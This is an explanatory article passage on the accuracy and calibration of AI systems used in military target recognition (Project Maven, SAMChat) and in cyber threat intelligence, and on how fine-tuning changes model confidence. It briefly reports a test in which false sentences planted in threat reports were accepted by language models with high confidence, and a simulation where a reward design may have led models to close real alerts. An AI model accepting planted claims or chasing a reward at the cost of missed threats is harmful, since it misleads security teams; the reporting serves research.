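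The article does not name the program or its developer, and it gives neither the number of images nor the accuracy on the first sensor. It also does not specify what the 25% is a share of. The figure is probably not the share of correct yes-or-no answers on an even mix of missiles and harmless objects, because guessing would get about 50% right. It could be the share of missiles that the program found, which would not measure false positives. It could also be the share of its detections that were real missiles, in which case three out of four detections were false positives.

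It is also unclear what the 90% measures. If it is the program's average confidence in the same answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points. A program that stated 90% every time and was right 25% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.61, where lower is better. Stating 50% every time, which gives users no information, would score 0.25, so they would have been better off without the program's confidence figures.

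The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so outsiders cannot tell which change lowered the accuracy. Later accounts have also made the result sound more general than it was. Military Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes only a test with a second sensor. Still, the case is unusual because an official gave figures for both the accuracy and the confidence of a military system.

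### How a change in the images damages accuracy and confidence together

A recognition network turns an image into a set of features, such as edges, shadows and shapes. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and a fixed formula converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the training images.

Suppose the training images show missile launchers from the side. The network may learn to rely on a long tube above a row of wheels. From overhead, the wheels are hidden and the tube looks like a narrow rectangle, which could be a lorry or a pipe. The network still applies the same weights. An ordinary classifier has no step that checks whether a new image resembles the training images, so nothing lowers its confidence when the features it learned no longer help identify a launcher.

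The bell-curve model from signal detection theory makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that half of all objects are missiles. On the training images, harmless objects have an average score of 0 and missiles an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 3. For an object with score x, the correct log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that it is a missile are:

log-odds = 3x − 4.5

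Each extra point of score multiplies the odds by about 20, and a well-trained network learns this. If a new sensor moves the averages to 1 and 2, d′ falls to 1 and the correct formula becomes x − 1.5. An extra point should now multiply the odds by only 2.7, but the network still multiplies them by about 20.

The next table compares this case with one in which only the missiles' scores change, for instance because snow covers them.

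| | Training images | Both kinds of object change | Only missiles change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless objects | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score, missiles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| d′ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 69% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| Real share of missiles when the network states 95% | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| Real share of missiles when the network states 18% | 18% | 38% | 62% |

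In this model, the correct formula multiplies the score x by d′, so discrimination and calibration get worse together. When d′ falls, each point of score should add less confidence, and a network that keeps its old formula becomes overconfident.

The two right-hand columns have the same d′, but an operator would see very different errors. In one, false positives more than quadruple. In the other, the false positive rate stays the same, but the system misses most of the missiles, many of them with high confidence that they are harmless. A drop in "accuracy" could reflect either problem, so testers need to report hits and false positives separately for each set of conditions.

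With labelled images from the new sensor, developers could correct the confidence in the middle column exactly by dividing the network's log-odds by three. The hit rate and false positive rate would stay at 69% and 31%, and improving both would require retraining on overhead images. Real networks will not shift as neatly as these bell curves.

Suitable images can be very hard to get. Defense One quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who traces this "brittleness" to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A company that builds driverless cars can collect more images by sending out more cars with cameras, but armed forces cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. They may have a lot of overhead or drone imagery and very little of any other kind. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images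 generated from real ones.

### SAMChat and its hundred civilian images

*SAMChat* (2025) describes a more successful case, in which fine-tuning greatly improved a general model's results. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, an open vision-language model that takes a picture and writes text about it, to recognize missile sites and other military installations in remote places from aerial images. The model has about two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

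The training set had only 101 military and 200 civilian images. A much larger model from the same family described each image, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote longer versions of the descriptions as step-by-step reasoning that ended in a conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on this text. They then trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several captions of the same image against one another. A caption of a military site scored higher if it contained a word such as "military", and a caption of a civilian scene scored higher if it did not, so the reward penalized false positives as well as misses. Captions also scored higher if they kept to the required format.

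The test set contained 203 military images, from places not in the training set, and 100 civilian images. A caption counted as a flag if its answer included "military", "missile" or "silo". The table gives the published counts for each training method and the d′ calculated from them.

| Training | Military images flagged (of 203) | Hit rate | Civilian images flagged (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
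| None | 39 | 19% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plain descriptions | 97 | 48% | 1 | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 148 | 73% | 4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 158 | 78% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 164 | 81% | 2 | 2.9 |

A lower threshold cannot easily explain the overall gain. In the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold enough to raise the untrained model's hit rate from 19% to 81% would also have raised its false positive rate from 1% to about 28%, but the final model's false positive rate was 2%. One intermediate step does look like a change of threshold. When the researchers replaced plain descriptions with step-by-step reasoning, the hit rate rose by 25 percentage points and d′ hardly changed. However, this comparison relies on a difference between one false positive and four, which could easily be chance.

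The researchers report precision of 99% before fine-tuning and 98% after it, but they calculate this figure from the civilian images alone, so it is the correct rejection rate. Two other models in their comparison flagged nothing and still received a "precision" of 100%. By the usual definition, precision was 97.5% before fine-tuning (39 of 40 flags) and 98.8% after it (164 of 166). Those figures are high partly because two thirds of the test images were military.

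GPT-4o, which the researchers tested without fine-tuning, flagged none of the 100 civilian images. That result is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any false positive rate from zero to about 3%, because a model that wrongly flags 3% of civilian scenes would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged two of the 100, which gives a 95% interval of 0.24% to 7% for its false positive rate.

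If an agency used the fine-tuned model to search 10,000 places, 10 of them military sites, the model would find about eight of the sites. Depending on where in that interval the true rate lies, it would also flag between 24 and 700 civilian places, so its precision could be from 25% to 1%. Narrowing the range would take thousands of civilian images.

The choice of civilian images is also a problem. The researchers took coordinates from a public list of the world's cities and shifted them slightly, which produced images of residential districts, outskirts and some farmland, while the military sites were in secluded areas. A model could do well on this test partly by learning to tell remote places from built-up ones. In practice, the difficult cases would be remote civilian sites, and a sample taken around cities will include few of them.

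The failures the researchers describe fit this worry. The model confused industrial facilities and circular fields with military installations. Some missile sites have launch pads arranged in a ring, so a round field in dry country can have much the same outline from above. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on geometric cues and suggest training it on more difficult examples. The model also missed sites under camouflage or dense vegetation.

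The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The researchers asked each model to describe the image, without asking whether it showed a military site. In a separate trial, the larger Qwen model identified 101 of 318 military images when given this open prompt and 245 when asked a direct yes-or-no question, with no training in between. Some of SAMChat's improvement may therefore come from learning to mention military features that the original model could already detect. The researchers give no false positive count for the yes-or-no question, so it is unclear how much. They also did not measure confidence, so the effect of this fine-tuning on calibration is unknown.

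### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built Maven's main platform, which combines the output of recognition models with many other sources. US forces have used the platform in the war with Iran.

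Project Maven's budget is classified and outsiders have little access to its test results, so the published accuracy figures come from journalists and officials, and they vary widely. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), also citing Manson, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and sometimes below 10%.

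In the most widely repeated comparison with people, reported by Bloomberg and summarized by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. The figures, as reported, don't include false positives, so if they are hit rates, we can't tell from them whether the soldiers or Maven discriminate better. Suppose the soldiers also called 16% of other vehicles tanks, and Maven only 2%. The soldiers' d′ would be 2.0 and Maven's 2.3, so Maven would discriminate better and have the stricter threshold. If both had the same false positive rate, the soldiers would clearly discriminate better. Kraus's "more than half" does concern false positives and means that the precision of the early detections was below 50%, but it comes without a hit rate.

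The training data probably explains the poor result in snow. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US forces had spent the previous years fighting insurgents in much warmer places. The Maven team collected more satellite imagery, pressed its contractors for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv.

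The retrained models began to find targets. Kraus reports that by May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, with a record of 267 in a day. This is good evidence that retraining can restore much of the performance a model loses when the images change. But images of a tank column mostly provide examples of threats. They could teach a model what a tank looks like in snow without giving it many examples of snow-covered tractors or lorries, which it needs to avoid false positives.

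These figures describe earlier versions of Maven, and the current models may be much better. In the March 2026 interview, however, Manson said automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on US attack drones. The developers had adapted Maven's algorithms to recognize Chinese warships, but the algorithms only sometimes succeeded. Some planners would accept mediocre recognition at sea. They argue that in a war over Taiwan, civilian ships would have had time to leave, so almost anything left in a given area would be hostile.

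This argument about the base rate is sound but limited. If 90% of the ships in an area are hostile, even a weak detector will have high precision there. But that precision depends on civilians having left, and it would fall sharply if they had not. Even if they had, friendly ships would still be at risk.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In December 2017, Maven's team installed it at an air base in Somalia used by US special forces. The first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so the images there should have been relatively similar to the training data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined whether civilian harm changed afterwards. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, published the analysis jointly with The Intercept, whose version was titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

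The analysis compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Only the other 19 deaths, which reflect a higher toll per strike, might indicate worse identification. The numbers are too small to be sure that the risk per strike rose. If it had stayed the same, a difference as large as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would still occur by chance about 20% of the time.

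Shortly before Maven's arrival, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. In signal detection terms, the government lowered the threshold for a strike, which would increase false positives even without AI.

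It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. Kraus reports that the special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only gradually came to use it with a contractor's help. Maven may therefore have had no influence on strikes for some of the "after" period. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules without a record of which strikes relied on Maven.

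No such record is public, and the military may not have one. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a different strike earlier in the year, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). The Somalia article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply mentions no supporting data.

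Shabibi acknowledges these difficulties and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample of cases. The analysis claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm either.

One strike in Syria illustrates how such a system can contribute to an error. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. While most surveillance was pointed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that he and the other two, who were his friends, had been driving home from work at an olive press.

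If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a hit in a test of object recognition. The false positive arose when people treated the vehicle as hostile, although its shape provided almost no evidence that it was. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

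## Language models fine-tuned on cyber threat reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured how fine-tuning affected the confidence of models that read reports of cyberattacks. SAMChat's developers did not measure this for their model.

Cyber threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks computer networks and how. Much of it circulates as written reports, each describing a campaign (a series of intrusions by one attacker) and often naming the group responsible. Security teams want these facts in a database so that software can look for the same attacker elsewhere. A false positive here is usually a wrong name or code, as when the model names a group that was not involved or gives the code for a software flaw that the attackers never used.

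### The experiment

Mezzi and colleagues used 350 real reports on campaigns that 86 groups carried out between 2008 and 2020. The average report has about 3,000 words, and the longest has more than 21,000. The length matters because earlier systems reached 83% to 97% precision on inputs of only 18 to 106 words, according to *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026).

The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the reports to training and kept 30%, about 105, for testing. They used three general models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. They tested each model with instructions alone, then with solved examples in the prompt, and then after fine-tuning on the training reports and their correct answers.

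In the extraction task, the model read a report and listed the campaign (the attacker's name and a starting date), the attacker, the vulnerabilities and the attack vectors. Vulnerabilities are software flaws with standard codes such as CVE-2024-41010, and attack vectors are the techniques used to exploit them. In the generation task, the model was given only a group's name and a short description, and had to supply the group's goals, type, country, vulnerabilities and attack vectors from memory.

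The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high.

### Confidence from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers could see these probabilities for only one of the three models, GPT-4o, so they measured calibration only on that model.

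The model gave its answers in JSON, a format with a labelled field for each fact. The researchers picked out the tokens in one field, such as the attacker's name, and multiplied their probabilities:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a name takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the confidence is their product, 0.85. The researchers compared these figures with the correct answers to calculate the ECE and the Brier score.

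The product of the token probabilities is the probability of writing one exact string, not the probability that the claim is true. Ten tokens at 0.98 each give 0.82, so long names look less certain than short ones. A model might also assign nearly all its probability to one attacker but split it evenly between the names "APT41" and "Winnti Group", which Qian's scoring treats as the same group. Its confidence in either name would then be about 50%. Overconfidence is more dangerous than these underestimates. A model can copy a name from the report with near-certain probability even if the report mentions that group only as background.

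### Results when GPT-4o read the report

| Fact to extract | F1, instructions only | F1, fine-tuned | ECE, instructions only | ECE, with examples | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Attacker | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack vectors | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o less accurate and worse calibrated at naming both the campaign and the attacker. For campaigns, calibration seems to have worsened mainly because accuracy fell, rather than because confidence rose. Before fine-tuning, the model was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.25, so its average confidence was probably about 97%, which left little room for an increase. After fine-tuning, it made about 50% more errors and remained nearly certain of its answers.

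For vulnerabilities, GPT-4o's calibration improved and its precision rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71, but its hit rate fell from 0.87 to 0.69, so it missed 31% of the vulnerabilities instead of 13%. ECE covers only the answers a model gives, so it does not count these omissions. Gemini's precision rose more, from 0.69 to 0.81, and its hit rate fell further, from 0.90 to 0.63. This trade-off looks more like the result of a stricter threshold than of better discrimination.

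The clearest success was Gemini on attack vectors, where F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Precision rose from 0.68 to 0.89 and hit rate from 0.74 to 0.84. Changing the threshold alone would not normally improve both. The researchers could not see Gemini's token probabilities, so it is unknown whether its confidence also became more reliable.

The prompt also made the task easier by limiting the answers to values that occur in the dataset. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), general models had to label individual sentences with any of 211 attack techniques. The best F1 score was 0.22 when the models could not look up reference material.

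### Results from memory

When GPT-4o had no report to read, fine-tuning made it better at stating a group's goals but worse at naming the group's country. For goals, F1 rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.13 to 0.08. For country, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.60 and ECE rose from 0.19 to 0.35.

ECE changed most for vulnerabilities, rising from 0.15 to 0.91. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o was nearly always wrong on this task, with an F1 score of 0.08, so its ECE could be 0.15 only if its confidence was usually low. After fine-tuning, its F1 score was 0.00 and its average confidence was around 90% or higher, possibly because the training answers named specific codes without any sign of doubt.

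Few analysts could recite the codes a group has exploited either; they would look them up. The result therefore matters most for a chatbot that answers questions about attackers without consulting a source. It does not show that the same model would invent codes when reading a report.

### A wrong attribution in an automated pipeline

A security team that receives thousands of reports might let software accept any fact with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to an analyst. If the confidence were calibrated, no more than about 10% of the accepted facts would be wrong.

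This filter would catch few of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's wrong answers about campaigns, even if the cut-off were raised to 95%. The ECE and the Brier score were both 0.48, as they would be for a model that was about 100% confident every time and right 52% of the time. Out of 1,000 campaign answers, the filter would accept nearly all, and about 420 would be wrong based on the F1 score, or 480 based on the calibration figures.

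An accepted error then spreads to detection rules and shared databases. Suppose a report describes an intrusion by one group and mentions another as background, and the model records the second group as the attacker. The pipeline loads that group's known tools and internet addresses into its detection rules. Harmless traffic that resembles them sets off alarms, and nobody searches for the real attacker's tools. If the team shares its database, the false attribution also enters other organizations' records, where an analyst may mistake it for independent confirmation, as the Patriot operators did with two reports of one missile.

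Qian tested how easily text can mislead newer models by inserting one false sentence into each of 45 reports. When the sentence blamed an invented culprit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted it in 73% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 96%. Their average stated confidence in planted claims was 98% and 86%, respectively, about the same as for true ones. The test is somewhat harsh, since a person asked to summarize the altered report might also repeat the false sentence. But a filter based on the models' stated confidence would not catch the planted claims.

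### How reliable the figures are

With about 105 test reports, a score near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. The rise in ECE for campaigns is too large for chance to explain easily. The evidence is weaker for the rise for attackers, from 0.16 to 0.25, and the fall for vulnerabilities, from 0.28 to 0.18, because differences of that size would occur about one time in ten even if fine-tuning had no effect.

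Mezzi and colleagues ran each extraction test ten times and published intervals only about 0.02 wide. These intervals measure how much a model's answers vary when it rereads the same reports, so they don't account for how the choice of test reports affects the scores. Some of the main scores also lie outside their intervals. For example, fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 0.58 on campaigns, but the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.56.

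A more serious problem is that the fine-tuned extraction scores for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 are identical to two decimal places in every row, for precision, hit rate and F1. The fine-tuned scores from memory are identical too. Before fine-tuning, the two models had different scores on every extraction task. Such exact agreement looks more like a copying error than the result of fine-tuning teaching both models the same stock answers. Until someone explains it, the two models should count as one result, and it is uncertain which of them the accuracy figures describe. The calibration figures are less doubtful because they required token probabilities, which only GPT-4o supplied.

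The figures for attack vectors are also hard to reconcile. From memory, the fine-tuned GPT-4o had a precision of 1.00, so every attack vector it named was correct. But its Brier score was also 1.00, the worst possible, which would mean that every answer was wrong and given with complete confidence. The calibration analysis probably counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right, and the model named just 9% of the attack vectors. ECE and F1 therefore can't be compared for this field.

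Qian later matched 354 campaigns in the same collection to only 315 reports. If some reports cover several campaigns, a random split by campaign could put the same report in both the training and test sets. This overlap would favour the fine-tuned models, so it cannot explain why they got worse.

The evidence shows that fine-tuning can badly damage calibration on real threat reports, but it comes from one model and one collection of reports, so it cannot show how often this happens.

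### Newer models on the same reports

Nobody appears to have repeated the fine-tuning part of the experiment with newer models. One obstacle is access to token probabilities. The GPT-5.4 service that Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used in *CorrectGuard* did not expose them, and neither did the services available to Qian.

Qian instead tested newer models without fine-tuning, on the same collection and split, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. ECE ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1-Sol did no better than the two low-cost models. These figures look far worse than GPT-4o's, but Qian also scored more strictly, counting every vulnerability code a model listed as a prediction, although the answer key contained only the main ones. Precision for vulnerabilities was 0.06 to 0.07, compared with about 0.7 in the 2025 experiment. Such gaps are common in this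 field. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, found that a single choice in the testing procedure could shift a score by more than 80 percentage points.

Qian estimates that 66% of the false positives were names or codes that the report mentioned only as background. Another 20% were relevant but missing from the answer key, and only about 1% had no support in the text. These percentages are approximate because other language models labelled the errors.

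Asking the same question five times and counting how often an answer recurred gave a much better calibrated measure of confidence than the model's stated confidence. For vulnerabilities, this reduced ECE from 0.84–0.94 to 0.16–0.21. It also helped separate likely errors from likely correct answers, but it failed on the planted sentences because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Token probabilities can also be corrected. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers divided the scores behind GPT-4o's probabilities by 4.1, a number fitted on separate questions, and obtained an ECE of 0.046 on general questions rather than threat reports. A similar correction fitted on labelled reports might have reduced some of the overconfidence that Mezzi and colleagues measured, but no correction could have made the vulnerability codes produced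 from memory useful.

### Models fine-tuned on alerts and code

The best recent evidence on a fine-tuned security model comes from the security company CrowdStrike, where Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 388,000 alerts that people had labelled malicious or benign (*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*). The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. That reasoning usually states the conclusion already, so the label's token probability is close to 100% whether the label is right or wrong.

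The researchers therefore trained another model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and estimate the probability that the label was correct. They set its cut-off so that 98% of the alerts it closed automatically were benign in two weeks of validation data. In the following week's test data, the share fell to 90.8%. If that week had the same mix as a sample of 1,000 alerts from it, the system would have closed roughly 1,100 real threats. For a simpler model that gave a label without reasoning, the share stayed at 98%, but that model could close only 22% of the benign alerts, compared with 65% for the system with reasoning.

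Fine-tuning improved discrimination here. The original model had a d′ of about 0.8, and the fine-tuned model's 83% accuracy requires a d′ of at least about 1.8. Its advantage over a much larger general model is less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 was 67% accurate, but it flagged 47% of the threats and less than 3% of the benign alerts, which also gives a d′ of about 1.8. In the bell-curve model, a more lenient threshold would have raised its accuracy to about 83% without any fine-tuning.

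In another study, fine-tuning changed little except the models' threshold for flagging code. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested 15 fine-tuned models on 834 samples of Linux code, half with a known flaw and half with the flaw repaired. The best score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models labeled almost everything vulnerable and others almost everything safe. "Calibration" in the title refers to this shift in threshold, and the study does not measure ECE.

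*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulation in which fine-tuning made stated confidence useless. Every training answer gave a confidence of 0.9, so the fine-tuned models always stated 0.9. The requirement of at least 0.9 confidence to close an alert therefore never prevented a closure. After one round of supervised fine-tuning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning raised this rate to between 43% and 86% in six runs, while a second round of supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13%.

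The reward may have caused the increase. It gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and none for sending it to an analyst. For a real attack, it deducted 1 point for closing the alert and gave half a point for sending it to an analyst. Under these rules, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to an analyst when the chance of an attack is below 40%. Canale could not check whether the models had learned this threshold, because their stated confidence never changed.

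## Why fine-tuning changes a model's confidence

Developers usually fine-tune a model to improve its answers, but this also changes its confidence. Whether calibration improves or worsens depends on the training method, how long training lasts and what the model already knew. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, while reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to leave a model nearly certain of all its answers.

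### What the training loss does to confidence

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For one example:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the labelled answer. Suppose the model must choose between "hostile" and "harmless", and the label is "hostile". Its answer is wrong at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.92, and right at p = 0.6, where the loss is 0.51. Raising p above 0.6 can't improve accuracy on this example, but it still lowers the loss, to 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training keeps raising p.

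Fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss does not harm calibration if there are enough varied examples. Suppose 70% of objects with a certain blurred outline are hostile, and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the other 30%. A model that gives every such object a probability q of being hostile has an average cross-entropy loss of −0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, which is the calibrated answer. At q = 0.99 it rises to 1.39, because the loss on each harmless object is much larger. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues on these grounds that supervised fine-tuning naturally promotes calibration, as long as the training data represent the real task.

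The model becomes overconfident when it can tell the training examples apart. A large network that sees the same thousand objects several times can memorize an incidental detail of each one, such as a shadow, and push every p towards 1. On new objects with the same outline, it will still be right only 70% of the time, but it will be nearly certain of its answers. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy loss.

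### Examples the model already knows

Guo and colleagues mostly trained networks from scratch, whereas a general model already knows many of the answers in its fine-tuning data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested whether this difference matters. They used Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They sorted the training questions into known and new by checking whether the model could already answer them correctly over several attempts. They then built six training sets of equal size, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% known questions.

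Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and even a share of one fifth made it somewhat worse. The same pattern held for mathematical and medical questions, and for three other models.

The training curves suggest why. When all the questions were known, accuracy on the test set stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing. When all the questions were new, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model already gives the correct answer to a known question a high probability, so training on it mostly makes the model more certain, while training on a new question has to change which answer the model ranks highest.

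Training on known examples also made the model's confidence less informative. Its average confidence was then above 85% for both right and wrong answers. The area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on new questions. If the same holds for images, a training set full of clear photographs of tanks would mostly make a general model more confident about what it could already recognize.

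Leaving out the known examples does not reliably improve calibration. When the researchers removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one set of questions and worsened on another. They also cite earlier research in which teaching a model new facts led it to make more false statements.

CogCalib keeps known examples in the training data but limits how much confidence the model gains from them. It treats an example as known if the loss is already below a threshold, which it updates during training. For those examples, it adds a penalty on excessive confidence. One version uses label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the right answer with a slightly lower figure. For new examples, it uses the ordinary loss.

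Across seven tasks, Llama3-8B's ECE was 57% lower on average with CogCalib than with standard fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, the version with label smoothing reduced ECE from 0.112 to 0.025 and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy, so distinguishing known from new examples seems to matter. The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters.

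### Preference training and its repair

Most chat models go through preference training before anyone specializes them. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate model trained to score answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) does not.

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their views would give A a probability of 70%, but preference training raises that figure well above 70%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that this "preference collapse" carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

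They then fine-tuned four such models on 3,000 questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. The light version trained the models only on the answers. The heavy version also trained them to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, light | ECE, heavy | Accuracy before | Accuracy, light | Accuracy, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
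| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

Light fine-tuning corrected most of the miscalibration without reducing accuracy. Heavy fine-tuning raised accuracy much more but undid some of the improvement in calibration. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90% and calibration was poor. The extra accuracy was mostly limited to the kinds of question in the training set. On a separate science test, the Llama model scored 80% after either version of the fine-tuning.

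Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off between accuracy and calibration with a threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A model below the threshold can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but some miscalibration is unavoidable above it. For a well-trained model, they bound the ECE at twice the difference between the model's accuracy and the threshold, so a model with 70% accuracy and a threshold of 60% could have an ECE of up to 0.20.

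The theory is hard to apply because nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given model. It also seems to describe only what training can achieve, so a correction made after training could get around it. For example, if a model is right 83% of the time, attaching a confidence of 83% to every answer would bring its ECE to zero without changing any answer, though the figure would be useless for picking out errors.

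### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The blurred outline that is hostile 70% of the time also shows how reinforcement learning differs. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one, and says "hostile" with probability q. Its average reward is:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy was lowest at q = 0.7. A model trained on this reward does best by always outputting "hostile", and the probability it assigns to that word no longer carries any information about the other 30%.

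Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Unless the training includes a term that preserves variety, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that SAMChat's developers used. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

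In the comparison closest to threat identification, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon trained three Qwen3 models on 500 prompts to label prompts as safe or unsafe (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*). The next table gives results on other prompts from the same collection.

| Model size | Measure | Before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
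| 1.7 billion | Accuracy | 82.2% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
| | ECE | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.122 |
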